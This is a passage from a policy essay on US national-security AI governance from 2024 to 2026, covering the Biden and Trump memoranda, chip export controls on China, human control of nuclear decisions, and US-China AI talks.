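Officials had answered some of these concerns on the press call, before the critics could read the documents. When Patrick Tucker of Defense One asked about AI tools that produce false information, one official said that agencies must approve any system before using it on national security work, that they would start with pilot projects, and that a group of lawyers was working on new legal questions. Tucker also raised the privacy risk of tools trained on data bought from brokers. The official talked about keeping such data from foreign adversaries but not about what American agencies might do with it. The memorandum partly addresses this by directing the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to review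 their policies on models trained on Americans' personal information. Nobody on the call offered outside oversight, which the civil liberties groups wanted most.

### Replacement under Trump

The 2024 memorandum stayed in force for more than sixteen months after Trump revoked the order that required it, until he replaced it on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds it along with its "associated guidance," which would include the framework. Trump gave officials 90 days, until September 3, to write a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, issue another classified annex and update Directive 3000.09.

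The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says Biden's memorandum burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them dangerously dependent on single vendors. The first charge may refer to the framework's rules on bias and its instruction to promote "equity and inclusion." The second is hard to reconcile with the memorandum's text, in which Biden told the procurement group to give the government access to a wide range of AI systems. Trump's memorandum also blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption. This is the reverse of Sullivan's argument, and the memorandum offers no more evidence for it than Sullivan did for his.

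A contract dispute explains some of the new provisions in Trump's memorandum. In February 2026, Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its Claude models to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and that the dispute went to court. Under the memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can disable or significantly change a system they depend on without the government's approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

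Michael Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen disagree in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* about how much changed. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, especially in holding commanders responsible for how their forces use AI. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, says Trump moved testing from a civilian standards body into the security agencies. That move was smaller than Nguyen suggests, because Biden had already left those agencies to evaluate the systems they wanted to use and had ordered the NSA and the Energy Department to run classified tests.

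Horowitz is right about the main direction, since both presidents wanted faster purchasing and more help for companies against foreign spies. The specific prohibitions changed much more. Trump's published text bans unlawful surveillance, censorship and ideological bias, but does not mention nuclear weapons or asylum decisions. The privacy group EPIC said in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum paid "lip service" to constitutional rights while giving agencies little information on how to protect them.

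The AI Safety Institute changed sooner. In December 2024, Liang reported that it had support from both parties and that committees in both houses of Congress had approved bills to establish it in law. On June 3, 2025, Lutnick announced in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But FedScoop found the institute's main role mostly unchanged, and NIST (2025) said it would remain the industry's main contact for testing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), it would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Those risks were already on Biden's list, but he had also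 wanted the institute's tests to cover discrimination, privacy and free expression where appropriate.

By late 2026 the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its position was less certain. The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. In November the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Biden had wanted the institute to report its findings formally each year through his national security adviser. The AP story also described the center as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for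 AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

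## Safety and competition with China

Both directives aimed to limit AI's dangers and keep the United States ahead of China. Sanger supports both aims but has mostly discussed them separately. He talked about competition in his 2024 interviews on computer chips, and about safety at the 2023 Aspen panel, where he asked about nuclear weapons.

### The case for export controls

Export controls restrict foreign sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Biden announced strict controls on China on October 7, 2022, a year before his AI executive order, and Japan and the Netherlands followed, according to Stanford CISAC's *The ‘Tech War’ With China Is More of a Great Race*. Dutch cooperation mattered because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. In the Wilson Center's *China’s Rise and Russia’s Invasion*, Sanger describes how Biden courted Mark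 Rutte, then the Dutch prime minister, to stop those machines from reaching China.

Sanger gives Biden most of the credit for restricting China's access to advanced technology, more than Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, does. Sullivan told The Wire China in early 2026 that the first Trump administration had "pioneered" the method by keeping ASML's best chipmaking machines out of China, and that Biden's team built it into a full strategy.

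Sanger argues that the controls gain time. On PBS he said they gave the United States a chance "to catch up," which makes sense for manufacturing, because Taiwan makes the best chips. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Biden had found a sanction that works, "or at least is effective." His evidence was that Xi had spent about an hour complaining about the controls when he met Biden in California in November 2023. Sullivan reasons the same way, saying that China wants the controls removed because they are effective. But China's complaints don't prove that the controls work, because a government can resent a rule that is expensive or humiliating and still find a way around it.

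Sanger did not expect the controls to hold China back permanently. He said they would "absolutely" push China to work harder on these technologies and convince it that Washington was trying to contain it. His view of how much time they would gain varied. In GZERO Media's *The next era of global superpower competition*, recorded in the spring of 2024, he said many officials hoped for ten years and "may well be right." In May he told the Council on Foreign Relations that the administration had probably gained less time than it thought.

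Sanger worried about China learning to make advanced chips mainly because of Taiwan. China needs the chips that Taiwan Semiconductor makes, which gives it a reason not to invade. This protection, known as the "silicon shield," weakens once China can make equally good chips. Ian Bremmer, who hosts the GZERO program, suggested that U.S. export controls damage the shield because they stop China from buying Taiwan's best chips and force it to develop its own. Sanger accepted "a little bit" of this, but thought China would develop them whatever Washington did.

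Sanger proposed using the time to build chip factories in the United States. Congress had set aside $52 billion for the industry. He put the cost of a factory at $15 billion to $20 billion, so the money would fully fund only about three. He wanted new funding every year, and argued that the factories would do more for long-term security than the same number of aircraft carriers.

### What the rules restrict

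Sanger wrote that the limit covered chips with "three nanometer circuitry and below" and the equipment to make them. The nanometer figure labels a generation of manufacturing technology, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The actual rules also covered much older generations. A timeline by Gamers Nexus, a computer hardware publication, shows that the first chips restricted in 2022 included Nvidia's A100, which Taiwan Semiconductor makes with a seven-nanometer process. The October 2022 rules also restricted equipment for making chips at 16 or 14 nanometers and below.

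The rules restrict AI chips mainly by performance, so Nvidia could design weaker chips to sell legally in China. One of these, the H20, became the most powerful AI chip Nvidia could export there, according to Connecticut Public (2025). In WBHM's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, the historian Chris Miller said even the H20 was better than many, perhaps most, Chinese chips. The controls were therefore broader than Sanger said, but they left Chinese companies with useful American hardware.

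### How much time the controls gained

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model so good that many commentators decided the controls had failed. DeepSeek reported that training an earlier model, V3, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time, which would cost roughly $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Gregory Allen, an AI policy expert who testified to Congress about the company, saw "some merit" in the argument that the controls had not restrained Chinese AI, but he rejected the conclusion that developers no longer needed large numbers of advanced American chips. DeepSeek had trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, so its success did not show that China could do without American hardware.

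Sullivan offered another explanation in February 2026 on CNN's *Amanpour* (2026). He said American models were still ahead, but Chinese companies could study a newly released model and quickly build a similar one, a practice called distillation. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that Washington accuses China of copying American AI this way and that China denies it. Chip controls do little to stop distillation. If Sullivan is right, Sanger had good reason to doubt how long the American lead in AI models would last.

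The evidence on chips is more favorable to the Biden administration. Rhodium Group, a research firm, compared Nvidia with Huawei, which makes China's leading AI chips. American government sources put Huawei's capacity for 2025 at 200,000 chips, while other sources put it at 700,000 or more. Nvidia had already shipped over 3.6 million of its newest Blackwell chips that year. The higher estimate for Huawei includes parts it obtained from Taiwan Semiconductor through two little-known Chinese front companies. China was building its own chip industry, as Sanger had predicted, but it was still far behind and partly dependent on Taiwan.

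Trump then gave up some of the time the controls had gained. In August 2025 he let Nvidia and AMD sell advanced AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. According to Fortune (2025), this made the controls "something like a bargaining chip." He later allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available in China. The speaker also said that China did not plan to match it for two years and might not make anything dramatically better for a decade.

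Sullivan objected that the sale solved China's biggest problem in advanced AI, its shortage of computing power. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had said in January 2025 that dropping the controls would be a "huge victory" for China (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip*).

Sanger forecast how fast China would catch up, but he did not predict that an American president would loosen the controls. He had, however, described the habit behind that decision when he told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2024 that Trump, in his first term, had been willing "to give away anything" for a trade deal.

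### In the loop or on the loop

Sanger asked his most detailed safety questions at the Aspen panel. Manuel had proposed in the Financial Times that countries start by agreeing to keep AI out of nuclear decisions. Bonnie Jenkins, another panelist and then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, said the United States, Britain and France had already agreed that humans must be involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons. She was trying to get more countries to join them.

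Sanger pointed out that "involved" could mean two things. From talking to people at the Pentagon, he understood that they had in mind a human on the loop, not necessarily in it. A person on the loop supervises a system that can launch without their approval, and has to notice a mistake in time to stop it. Sanger called the difference "a little bit of a distinction" that could be critical.

Manuel left the details of the Pentagon's position to Esper, but she called automatic launch "totally terrifying." She thought a ban on it was the most important place to start because everyone could agree on one. She said John Allen, a former head of the Brookings Institution, had led a private dialogue with the Chinese in which the participants had already agreed on a ban.

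Esper thought a person on the loop was enough for the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships, but that a nuclear decision needed a person in the loop. He still wanted AI to do much of the work before that decision. He said the Defense Department produced about 20 terabytes of data a day and did not use most of it. AI could search that data for signs that an enemy was preparing a nuclear strike, so that the president could decide faster.

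Sanger saw a danger in that speed. An adversary may be using AI too, he said, so even with a human in or on the loop, "you have shortened your decision space." Esper's plan might give an American president a few more minutes, but if China or Russia did the same, each side would have to worry about the other acting first. A president with very little time may also have no good way to check a computer's warning of an attack. Keeping a human in the loop solves neither problem. The 2024 framework's nuclear rule went a little further by also covering the information that a president relies on.

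### Verification and the speed of treaties

Sanger also asked Jenkins how anyone could verify such a limit. "We're not there yet," she said, and gave this as one reason traditional treaties might not work for AI. Her department was paying for projects to improve verification, some of them using AI. Sullivan said on CNN in 2026 that it was much easier to count missiles and warheads than to measure what an AI system can do.

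Near the end of the panel, Sanger suggested that treaties were too slow. He joked that covering the negotiations for the 2015 Iran nuclear deal had taken 15 months of his life. AI was developing so quickly, he said, that a treaty process might be "ridiculous," and even less formal agreements might not work because private companies controlled much of the technology.

Manuel disagreed. According to the Aspen Security Forum transcript, she wanted governments to try everything at once, including chip controls, which she expected to work "in part for a limited amount of time." She said countries should still negotiate, just as they keep laws against theft and murder even though some people break them. She also pointed out that the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology in 1946, when it was ahead, and that the first real nuclear arms control treaty came in 1963. This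 shows that an early proposal can eventually lead to a treaty, but the seventeen-year delay also supports Sanger's point, because that is a very long time in AI.

Esper thought the bigger danger was falling behind. He said that whoever mastered military AI first would dominate warfare for some time, and that the United States needed "to move faster and faster." He agreed with Sanger that treaties could not keep up, and said only that people needed to think about what could.

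### Talks with China from 2024 to 2026

Biden and Xi agreed at their November 2023 meeting that their experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Watson (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" in *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* but announced no agreement. The Americans also raised China's misuse of AI.

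A few days later, Sanger welcomed the talks, telling the Council on Foreign Relations that they allowed the two countries to discuss keeping AI "a million miles away" from nuclear command and control. He said he could not imagine such a conversation with Russia. But he thought relations had improved mainly because China's economy was in trouble, and he did not expect the improvement to last.

In June, Tarun Chhabra, a White House official who had helped lead the American delegation in Geneva, said China did not accept the American position that autonomous systems should be kept out of nuclear launch decisions. The Washington Times (2024) reported that during the Geneva talks China had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces. Chhabra still wanted the talks to continue, but said American technology controls should not be negotiated there.

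China changed its position within five months. On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Peru, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024) notes that China had never said this before. According to the White House transcript, a reporter asked Sullivan what had changed, since China had refused to sign a similar declaration in Seoul that fall. Sullivan said he could not speak to China's decision-making.

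Sullivan later called the agreement "the lowest of low hanging fruit," and said it had still taken a year to negotiate. That slow pace supports Sanger's doubts about formal diplomacy. The agreement leaves most of his Aspen questions open. It has no way to check compliance, it does not cover AI used to warn of an attack, and "human control" could mean either that a person must approve each action or that a person only supervises the system and can intervene.

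Little happened under Trump at first. When he met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as an area for cooperation, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. CNAS wanted experts from both countries to discuss AI in nuclear operations. Trump visited China in May 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a commentary from Shanghai, credits the visit with making discussion of AI more pragmatic. In September the two leaders agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

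They met again in Shenzhen in November. On November 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As Bessent described it, the agreement goes far beyond nuclear weapons and could affect drones and the choice of targets. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, says the agreement covers "major" military decisions and that neither government has explained how it will work. Jenkins had also used Bessent's word, "involved," in 2023, when Sanger asked what it meant.

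### Whether the two aims conflict

Sullivan expects clear rules to speed adoption, an idea he calls "a little bit counterintuitive" in Breaking Defense's *Clear guardrails mean faster progress on AI*. He also recalls Biden asking how he could be confident that agencies would follow the rules in a crisis. That question is hard for Sullivan because his argument is about how one government adopts technology in normal times. In a crisis, the pressure to drop a precaution comes from what the other side might do, and that pressure worried Sanger at Aspen.

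Sanger seems to think that the United States can restrict China's access to chips and negotiate with it about nuclear risks at the same time. The Lima meeting gives this view some support, because Xi criticized the export controls in his opening remarks and still agreed to the nuclear statement. That agreement was minimal, though, and nobody can tell from it whether China would have agreed to more without the controls.

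Some critics would put safety first. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and author, argued in a Times opinion article that the chip controls had failed and that the United States and China should negotiate on AI safety as Washington and Moscow once did on nuclear weapons, according to The Wire China. "Failed" is too strong, at least for hardware, given the figures on Chinese chip production, but his case for talks does not depend on that claim. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, both countries have an interest in stopping criminals and terrorists from using AI to launch cyberattacks or get biological weapons, regardless of which country has the better chips.

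Others think that agreements would weaken the United States. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) begin from the premise that governments are investing so heavily in AI because it could make a state much more powerful. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told Semafor that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and feared that a dialogue would lead to intellectual property theft.

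These objections are strong against any limit on the capabilities of AI models, because a country that cheated could gain a great deal and inspectors might never find out. They are much weaker against the nuclear agreement. Chhabra had described human control of nuclear launches as long-standing American policy, so what Biden agreed to in Lima didn't prevent the United States from doing anything it wanted to do.
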